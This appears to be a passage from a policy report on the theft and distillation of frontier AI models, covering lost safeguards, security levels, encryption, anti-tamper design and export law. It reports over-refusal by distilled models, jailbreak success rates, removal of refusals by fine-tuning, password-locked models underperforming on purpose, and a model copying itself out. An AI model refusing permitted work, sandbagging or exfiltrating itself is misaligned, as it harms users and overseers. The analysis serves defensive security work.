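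*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks eroded the student model's existing refusals in several model families. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary fine-tuning. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper's hypothesis is that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge but lose implicit limits.

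Distillation can also make a model more cautious, sometimes in the wrong places. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary chat models. In one test they also leaked private information about half as often. Evidence on this is limited, partly because evaluations of distilled models check whether skills have carried over but not whether safety has, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

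The Chinese models at the centre of the American accusations refuse plainly harmful requests. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later version, complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all the direct harmful requests it was given. Ubicloud, a cloud company, scored Kimi K2.6 at 98.1 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests and Claude Opus 4.8 at 98.5, though this was the company's own test.

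These refusals are fragile. Struppek and colleagues bypassed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals on 98% to 100% of requests, with little effort and no access to the weights. When CAISI tested an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, with a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round refusals), it answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models in the same evaluation answered 8%.

The safeguards on some Chinese models have gaps. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than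 other Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) similarly reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks.

In CAISI's safeguard tests, the American models had their filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. This is how customers would normally encounter each model, but the comparison doesn't show which models were better trained to refuse. When CAISI switched the filters off to measure ability, the American models developed exploits too. Some of the difference in the safeguard tests may therefore come from the filters, which no distiller could have copied.

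The measurements support the claim that distilled models have weaker safeguards that are easier to bypass, but contradict the broader claim that they have none. They don't show that distillation is the cause, because a company that never distilled anything could also have weak refusals if it spent little on them.

Chinese censorship can also disappear when a model is distilled. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. Censorship can vary with the language of the question. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

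### What a thief would want to keep

Thieves differ in which safeguards they would want to remove. A criminal group that wanted a hacking tool would have little reason to keep any refusals. A company that planned to sell a copied model would want to keep most of them, because its customers and regulators would expect the model to refuse dangerous requests. An activist who published the weights might change nothing and let others remove the safeguards.

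Armed forces would want to remove only some of a stolen model's safeguards. They would want it to stop refusing to help with targeting, weapons and attacks on networks, but they would still want it to follow orders, report uncertainty, and ask before doing something destructive. Safety training often improves these behaviours as well as teaching refusals. A state might also want to prevent its own staff from using the model to make a biological weapon or criticise the government.

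Even rare refusals are a nuisance in a long task. If an agent has a chance x of refusing at each step, and a chance e of making a serious mistake, the chance that it completes n steps without either is about

(1 − x)ⁿ × (1 − e)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of refusing (x) and a 0.1% chance of making a mistake (e) at each step, it completes a hundred-step task 33% of the time. If removing the refusals raises e to 0.5%, it completes the task 61% of the time, so the thief gains even though the model is five times as likely to make a mistake at each step. But if e rises to 2%, the completion rate falls to 13%, and the thief would have done better to leave the refusals in. An army has a further reason to be careful when removing refusals, because a serious mistake usually does more harm than a refusal.

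The best public example of selective removal, which involved no theft, is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity had fine-tuned it to answer questions the Chinese government censors. R1 has 671 billion weights, far more than the models in most academic tests. Perplexity reported that, in its own tests, the altered model answered these questions and was as good at mathematics and reasoning as before. The results concern political questions, but they suggest that a well-resourced thief could remove one group of refusals from a large model without much damage to its other abilities.

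Removing safeguards selectively can also go wrong. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. An army that trained a stolen model to write attack software might cause similar changes and discover them only later. The effect was weaker in some other models, and nobody has shown how it would appear in military use.

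These motives are largely inferred, because no state is publicly known to have run a stolen frontier model. Chinese military researchers adapted Llama, but its weights were open and the researchers published little about refusals. The demands of legal buyers hint at what armed forces value. *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, published by The Next Web, reports that President Trump ordered in June 2026 that no supplier should be able to cut off the military's AI. A state that steals a model would presumably want the same assurance that it will work when needed.

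A state that stole a model would also replace the safeguards it left behind with its own passwords, logs and approval rules, since it would not want every soldier or contractor to have the model. These would protect the state's own interests, not those of the countries it might attack, but they could still prevent some accidents and keep the copy from spreading to criminals.

### Running a model without its documentation

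A model's owner has test results, records of strange behaviour, instructions that make the model work well, and staff who remember why they made particular choices. None of this is in the weights, so someone who steals only the weights may run or retrain a system they don't understand. This could be dangerous if the model controls weapons or attacks networks on its own.

There is little direct evidence about this danger, but CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows a mild version of it. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. A thief with an unreleased model would have no published scores to compare with, and might not notice that a wrong setting had made the model worse.

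*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that student models trained on the work of an agent with a tendency towards destructive actions became more likely to choose such actions when their instructions were ambiguous. They still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. Their general abilities did not suffer, and the tendency was not visible in the training data, so someone who distilled a model without knowing its faults could reproduce them without noticing. But the experiment covered only two families of models, and the researchers had deliberately given the teacher the fault. When they gave a teacher a bad habit that appeared only after a trigger, the students did not acquire it.

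Several facts make the danger look smaller. The owner's tests would help a thief, but a capable thief can run its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish long reports on the models they release. Thousands of organisations already use open-weight models that they did not train. Even the developers understand their models only partly, so the thief's disadvantage is a matter of degree.

The disadvantage is probably greatest with an unfinished model. Its owner may have decided not to release it because of a serious fault that the thief does not know about. A thief rushing to catch up with a rival might also skip the tests that would reveal the fault. An insider who copied the test reports along with the weights would avoid part of this problem, so taking more of the owner's work could make the stolen model safer to use.

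### Permissive action links

Nuclear weapons have a safeguard that is meant to survive theft. In 1960 members of a US congressional committee visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft under very light guard. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered that nuclear weapons stationed with the allies should have permissive action links, which are locks inside the weapon that block the signals needed to arm it until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

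The lock works because of where it is. The designers placed it deep in the weapon, so a thief has to take the weapon apart to get round it, and may break it in the process. A thief also has only one copy and a few guesses. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, the chance of guessing correctly is

10 ÷ 10⁶ = 1 in 100,000

A determined state could still take out the nuclear material and build a new weapon, but that would need time, facilities and skill.

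Model weights are not locked by default. They are numbers in a file, and any suitable program can use them to run the model. If the owner's program requires a password before it loads the file, the thief can use a different program. A limit on wrong guesses does not help either, because the thief can switch to a fresh copy of the file after each one. At a thousand guesses a second, trying every six-digit code would take less than 17 minutes.

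Encryption is a better safeguard because a thief who takes an encrypted file without the key cannot use it, and a long key is impossible to guess. But accelerators cannot ordinarily run a model on encrypted weights, so the owner's machines have to decrypt them first. A thief who copies the decrypted weights from a running system can run the model anywhere, unless the owner has tied it to particular hardware. By contrast, unlocking one nuclear weapon doesn't unlock any others.

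Researchers have also trained password locks into a model's weights. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They wanted to know whether testers could find a model's hidden abilities. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. As with refusals, the ability was still in the weights, so further training could remove the lock.

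Locks can also fail because their users dislike them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. An armed force might object to a lock on its AI for the same reason, especially if the supplier held the key.

### Which losses are automatic, cheap, hard or unknown

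The table grades what happens after someone steals a general model's complete weights and runs them on ordinary hardware. The last row covers distillation.

| Safeguard | Grade | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, account checks, monitoring and human approval | Lost automatically | The thief may build replacements that serve its own interests |
| The owner's power to repair or withdraw the model | Lost automatically | The copy falls behind as the owner's later models improve |
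| Ordinary trained refusals | Cheap to remove | Many exploit-writing requests do not trigger them anyway |
| Refusals hardened against fine-tuning | Cheap to remove from small models | A skilled thief has to search for settings that work |
| The absence of a dangerous ability | Hard to overcome by training alone | Information in the prompt can partly replace it |
| Only the refusals of military tasks, with reliability kept | Unknown | R1 1776 suggests that it is feasible for some subjects |
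| Safe use without the owner's tests and records | Unknown | An unfinished model is probably the most dangerous |
| Refusals in a distilled copy | Depends on the new developer | Recent Chinese models refuse direct requests but are easy to bypass |

The grade for ordinary refusals is the best supported, because many groups have removed them from many models. Tests of hardened refusals mostly used models hundreds of times smaller than the largest current ones. A very large model might be harder to alter without damage, but R1 1776 is a reason to doubt it. The owner of a closed frontier model could test this by attacking a copy of that model.

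## Protecting research and limiting what a copy is worth

A thief can strip most safeguards from a stolen model, so the owner has to prevent the theft or make sure a copy is of little use. Most published work on both approaches is about commercial frontier models. Anti-tamper design is the exception, because armed forces developed it for equipment an enemy might capture.

### RAND's five security levels

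For each security level, RAND describes an example system that should stop attackers of the matching class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some defining measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-factor login, restricted access to the weights, a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, physical security keys for login, outside security reviews |
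| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, monitoring of staff for signs of insider theft |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Encrypted computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, specialised hardware for every outside connection |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources |

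SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still lose files to an employee like Ding. From SL3 upwards, the defender assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected way in, and relies on several independent layers of security. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently had a 10% chance of failing, two would both fail 1% of the time and four would all fail 0.01% of the time. The real benefit is smaller because layers that depend on the same administrator's account can all fail together.

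RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A second, less secure copy of the weights can make the protection around the first useless.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has publicly tested a complete SL4 or SL5 system against a real state attack.

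### Levels for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. Each insight level adds measures to the corresponding security level (SL) for weights. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

ISL1 adds only four measures, including software that watches important computers for intruders. From ISL2 upwards, the main tool is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional Dr. Chen, who selects training data. Another team has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

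In a company with no compartments or basic security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but any employee can still open the recipe, so a thief needs only one employee's login. At ISL2 the other team's leader sends Dr. Chen a summary, relying on judgement rather than formal rules.

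At ISL3, the recipe gets a codeword, and everyone with access signs a separate secrecy agreement. If a member of the recipe team sends Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques, monitoring software raises an alert because their two teams have never exchanged material before. At ISL4, two people also have to approve the summary, which carries a hidden marker that identifies Dr. Chen if it leaks. Each team has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls all of her team's servers still cannot read the recipe.

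By ISL5 the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule. A spy would need a separate operation against each group.

The scenario assumes that a useful summary can leave out the secret. That is possible for a complicated recipe, but not when the insight is that a certain kind of data works unusually well, because any helpful answer would reveal it. Researchers also often need to combine ideas from several fields, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise this as a particular difficulty at ISL5.

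The security levels for insights are harder to reach than those for model weights because a company cannot keep an idea on a few guarded servers. Protecting ideas means restricting what people say, where they work and whom they meet. Experts with a background in intelligence mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

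### The draft SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues begin to turn SL5 into specific requirements. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its participants include security staff from frontier developers, data-centre operators and, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, chip suppliers and national security leaders. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

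The draft calls for an air-gapped network, with no connection to any outside network. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the machines that use the protected weights directly. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in the enclaves, but they can experiment more freely in confined parts of the wider network, which do not hold the weights.

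The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and double-door entrances that admit people one at a time. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Metal enclosures around the enclave's computers must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because an attacker could learn something from them. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

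The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most ordinary controls to existing US government standards. It mentions that a misbehaving AI model could try to copy itself to outside systems, but includes no measures specific to that danger. It leaves the details of staff vetting to a separate document.

Thiergart and colleagues list several problems they have not solved. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody can reliably detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. Large transfers between enclaves have to be made on encrypted storage devices, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

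The draft is mainly for a company whose models are close to automating AI research and are worth more inside the company than on sale. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a conference talk, left open whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5. A programme like Project Glasswing, as it now runs, could not meet the draft's requirements, because about 200 organisations reach the model over networks. It could instead bring their source code into the isolated network and send back reports, but this would be slower and each organisation would have to hand over its code. A military programme that already works in secret facilities would have less to change.

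Other standards are less demanding or at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, gives basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) connects the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines gaps in existing standards, considering threats from both states and sophisticated insiders. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that a specification from the European standards body ETSI calls for operators to protect models during storage, transmission and processing. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national American effort to reach SL5.

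### Fewer people and machines with access

When fewer people can reach the weights, a spy has fewer people to recruit, deceive or impersonate. Suppose each authorised person has a 0.1% chance per year of helping a thief. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 18% with 200 people and 2% with 20.

Requiring two people to approve each sensitive action helps even more. If a thief needs two willing accomplices, the yearly chance of finding them falls to about 1.8% among 200 people and 0.02% among 20. These figures are based on people turning independently, but a spy who has recruited one employee may use that person to recruit another. A busy colleague may also approve a request without reading it.

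Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others called this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to give researchers software that lets them run or fine-tune the model without reading the weights file. A researcher can then do most of their work, but a thief with the researcher's password cannot simply copy the weights.

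Every server with a copy of the weights needs guarding, and every program on it may contain a flaw that lets an intruder in. Keeping the weights on a few servers with very little software leaves the defender less to check.

### Encrypted memory during use

Encrypted weights are usually decrypted while the model runs, so an intruder who controls the host, the computer that manages the accelerator, may be able to read them. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this by allowing calculation on the weights while they stay encrypted, but it is far too slow for a large language model.

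Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights inside the hardware. The accelerator has a secret key built in at the factory and starts only with software signed by its maker. It sends the owner of the weights a signed record of its identity and software, a step called attestation. If the record is correct, the owner releases the key that decrypts the weights. The accelerator then blocks the host from part of its memory, decrypts the weights there and runs the model. It encrypts the results before giving the host access again.

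RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next important step in protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for full-scale use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues find that gaps remain. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory protection depends on a secure area of the host's processor and is not controlled by the accelerator itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

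In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, a physical attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys from the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors, and showed that these keys could also be used to undermine the attestation of Nvidia accelerators. An attacker has to reach the server to install the device, so confidential computing still needs guards and locked doors.

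A compromised host might also leak the weights by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone. The draft SL5 standard suggests having the accelerator check the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that the company has already checked. Neither encryption nor these checks would prevent distillation, because the model still has to give its answers to users.

### Limits on outgoing data

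Model weights are much larger than most of what needs to leave the machines that run the model. A defender can use this difference by fitting hardware that lets out only a fixed amount of data per second. An intruder who takes over the software still cannot raise the limit. The shortest time for copying a file out is

time = file size ÷ permitted rate

Copying out a one-terabyte file at one megabyte a second takes a million seconds, or about twelve days. At a hundredth of that rate, it takes more than three years. The table applies the formula to several assets, using rough sizes.

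| Asset | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second | At 1 kilobyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| List of software flaws, 400 megabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| Code for a training pipeline, 2 megabytes | 2 seconds | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |
| An insight in one sentence, 200 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | 0.02 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

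No practical limit on the rate of outbound data can prevent the theft of the sentence. Even at one byte a second, its 200 bytes could be sent in 200 seconds, and an employee could remember it without sending anything. The limit also does little to protect the findings of a flaw-finding programme.

Twelve days may be enough for a defender who is watching for unusual traffic, but not for one who takes months to notice an intruder, as Google did with Ding. A thief can also shorten the transfer time by storing each weight less precisely. Halving the file size halves the time, but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

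A public service needs a much higher limit than a research laboratory. If 10,000 customers each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the service has to let out two megabytes a second. A thief who used all of this would have the terabyte in less than six days, but the customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who took only 1% of the traffic to avoid attention would need about 19 months, by which time the model would be worthless to a rival seven months behind.

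RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They probably disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the traffic, such as removing the model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. The enclave's model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to carry out.

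Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. It expected to lower them over time, until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights without being noticed first. It did not publish the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

### Anti-tamper design for equipment in the field

None of this protects a drone that has come down behind enemy lines, because the enemy can take it apart without using a network. The US Defense Department has had an anti-tamper policy for such equipment since 1999. Under its 2015 directive, the policy is meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical technology. Each weapons programme identifies the parts an enemy would most want, considers how likely an enemy is to obtain them and how much harm would follow, and chooses protection to match.

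Designers can protect chips with encryption, sensors that erase secret keys, and coatings that destroy the chip if anyone tries to remove them. Automatic erasure matters because people under pressure often fail to destroy everything. In April 2001, for example, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan. The crew attacked the equipment with an axe and poured coffee into it, but left much of the secret material intact.

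The same methods could protect a model on a drone. The owner would encrypt the weights and, shortly before launch, load the key into memory that loses its contents without power. A crash that cut the power would erase the key and leave the stored weights unreadable. If the battery survived, a sensor in the case could still erase the key and the decrypted weights in the accelerator's memory.

This protection can disable a working drone. If a sensor wrongly erased the key on one flight in 500, a force flying 10,000 missions would lose 20 of them. That failure rate might be acceptable for cheap interceptors but not for the only radar guarding a city. Anti-tamper parts also cost money and take up space. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that adding them late in a programme could disrupt its budget and schedule.

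Repeated captures are a further weakness. If an enemy recovers 300 drones and has a 1% chance of extracting the model from each, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Giving every drone a different key does not help if they all carry the same weights.

The owner can also limit what the drone carries. A model for recognising three types of aircraft reveals less than one trained on everything in the owner's archive. Recordings of earlier flights can stay at the base.

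### Weights that run only on authorised hardware

Some researchers have tried to make stolen weights useless on any hardware except the owner's. In 2020 Abhishek Chakraborty and colleagues trained image classifiers whose calculations depended on a secret key built into a chip. Without the key, the same weights were 73 to 80 percentage points less accurate. The owner could publish the weights, because only people with the right chip could use them properly.

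In NNSplitter (2023), Tong Zhou and colleagues changed a small number of weights in a finished model and kept the correct values in protected hardware. In one test, altering 275 of more than 11 million weights reduced an image classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. The protected hardware needs to store very little, so the rest of the model can run on an ordinary accelerator.

These locks are weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. The thief has nearly all of a trained model and may be able to repair it with further training, much as fine-tuning restored the abilities of password-locked language models. In 2024 Ziqi Zhang and colleagues examined several designs that kept only part of a model in protected hardware, and found that attackers could use similar public models to recover much of what the designs were supposed to hide. Most tests used image classifiers far smaller than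 a frontier model, so it is unclear how well either the locks or the attacks would work on a model with a trillion weights.

Encrypting the whole file and releasing the key only to authorised accelerators, as in confidential computing, gives stronger protection. A thief would then also have to steal an authorised accelerator, defeat its security or obtain the key. The protection is permanently lost if anyone extracts the decrypted weights.

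Locks are most useful when an owner has to put its model on somebody else's premises, such as a military base or a customer's data centre. Armed forces may still object if the supplier holds the key, and a damaged link to the key server could disable the model during a war.

### Where developers stand

Frontier developers publish policies on how they protect their models, but the policies use different terms and give little detail. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It said they included more than 100 security controls and should stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. They were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target Anthropic. Because it excludes sophisticated insiders, the standard is narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. When it presented a revised policy in February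 2026, Anthropic repeated RAND's view that SL5 is not currently possible.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly, but as recommendations for models with particular abilities. Its 2025 framework recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could greatly help cyberattackers and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. It adds that SL4 would work only if the whole industry adopted it. The framework does not say which level the company has reached.

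OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security for models whose abilities it rates "High" or "Critical", but does not use RAND's levels. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see or discuss new projects, added fingerprint scans and blocked unapproved internet connections.

xAI's framework of August 2025 says that its security is sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor", which leaves out states altogether. Meta's framework of February 2025 promises protection against theft for its most dangerous models, as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. For the Llama models whose weights Meta published, secrecy was not an aim.

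All these statements are self-reported, and no outside body has publicly confirmed them. A policy can also describe what a company intends to do rather than what it has done. An auditor could check some of the claims without publishing sensitive details, for example by counting the people who can access the weights and trying to send a harmless file as large as the weights out of the network.

Outside assessments are more critical but rest on limited evidence too. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might be starting on SL4, while others were much further behind. She said these were her own estimates and that nothing of the kind was public. She works closely with the companies, but she also co-leads the task force that promotes SL5.

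Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier written a report on AI risks for the US State Department, published a harsher assessment in April 2025. The new report concluded that all the leading American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage. According to TIME, it described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. It also cited a former OpenAI researcher who said the company had left reported weaknesses unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Gladstone removed sensitive details from the version it shared, so readers cannot check its most serious claims.

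The International AI Safety Report 2026 reports no confirmed thefts of model weights, but this is little evidence of how well developers are defended against states. Available assessments suggest that in 2025 most developers were better defended against ordinary criminals than against a determined intelligence service. Their security may have improved since then, but the public evidence does not show by how much.

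### The operating cost of security

The lower levels require little extra because they consist mostly of good practice that a careful company would follow anyway. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the restrictions become noticeable at ISL3, where employees can no longer use personal devices for research or plug in removable storage. At ISL4 the company reviews what staff publish and post on social media, restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report certain relationships. It also makes them take holidays, partly because whoever covers an insider's job may discover the scheme.

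ISL5 bans remote work on algorithmic insights, restricts travel and may require staff to live at or next to the laboratory. Staff would need a government clearance or an equivalent check to access some insights, and access might be limited to citizens of one country. Thiergart considers American clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreign specialists in hard-to-fill positions. She also warns that extreme compartmentalisation would make research prohibitively slow, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre.

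Strict security can slow research and so reduce the lead it is supposed to protect. Suppose it slows a company by 10%, so that the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would bring a rival six months closer, the security is worthwhile only if it reduces the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points. The true threshold could be higher, because part of the thief's gain is temporary. It could also be much lower for a defensive programme, where a theft can also expose missile defences or unfixed software flaws.

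Security measures that involve buildings, chips and people also take years to prepare. A shielded facility needs a suitable site, specialised construction and official accreditation. Chip makers have to include protective features before they finish a design, so a developer that asks for them once the accelerators are on sale has to wait for a later generation. Vetting hundreds of employees takes time, and some may leave rather than accept the new rules.

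RAND therefore advises companies that expect to need a high security level soon to start on its slowest parts while still completing the lower levels. The early spending may be unnecessary if the company's models never become important enough to attract a top-priority state operation. Thiergart suggests that governments share the cost, for example by offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a certain security level.

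## Law, export controls and the cost of secrecy to defenders

A developer's own security can work against any attacker, but the law affects only people and companies that a government can reach. It can punish a thief, restrict who may use a model, or require its owner to protect it. Most of the laws below concern commercial AI. Older laws, such as those on espionage and arms exports, also protect secret military programmes.

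### What trade-secret law can punish

Stealing a trade secret is a crime under American federal law. Prosecutors must show that the information is valuable because others do not know it, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Model weights, training code and unpublished methods can all qualify as trade secrets. An individual faces up to ten years in prison, or 15 for economic espionage. Since 2016 owners have also been able to sue in federal court for damages and for an order barring use of the stolen material.

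Before a theft, the law works mainly by deterrence. It also gives companies a reason to restrict access and keep logs, because a developer that lets every employee copy a training recipe may later be unable to prove that the recipe was secret. After a theft, a court can imprison the thief and keep a copied product off the American market, but it can't erase a copy in another country. If the thief publishes the weights, they are no longer secret, and the owner has little legal recourse against the people who download them.

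Deterrence works best on people who live within reach of a court, as Ding did when he took Google's files. Intelligence officers who stay in their own country risk little. But Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet an engineer from GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines. Belgian police arrested him, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

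This law fits distillation poorly. It allows reverse engineering, studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works, and a distiller can claim to have done much the same with a model's answers. The developer also sends those answers to anyone who pays, so it is hard to call them secret. Just Security suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers, may fit more directly because the distillers used fraudulent accounts. CNAS says such accounts may also involve wire fraud. Under either law, suspects in China would be hard to bring to trial. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its AI models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

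### Weights as controlled goods

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. They also cover the release of technology to a foreign national inside the country, since that person could take the knowledge home. The United States tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights.

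The new rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is over thirty times the computing Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, a middle group faced limits on the computing power they could import, and countries under arms embargoes got almost none. The middle group included every country not in the other two, and several allies objected to being in it.

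The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the administration rescinded it, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. In practice, no company had to apply for a licence under it.

Requiring a licence to export model weights restricts their owner but does not directly stop a thief. It can still prevent some thefts by stopping companies from putting copies in poorly guarded data centres abroad. After a theft, prosecutors could charge whoever sent the weights abroad with illegal export, without having to show that the owner had kept them secret. The 2025 rule would have done much less to protect algorithmic insights, because it controlled the weights but not the methods behind them.

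Controls on chips work differently, by limiting what a thief can do with stolen work. They slow someone who has stolen insights more than someone who has stolen weights. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted its shipments. But about 900 accelerators, roughly 0.1% of the number approved, could run 10,000 agents on a model the size of K2, so the controls would have to block almost every chip to stop a state from running a stolen model.

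In early December, Congress was preparing to tighten export controls. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill.

### The order of 12 June 2026

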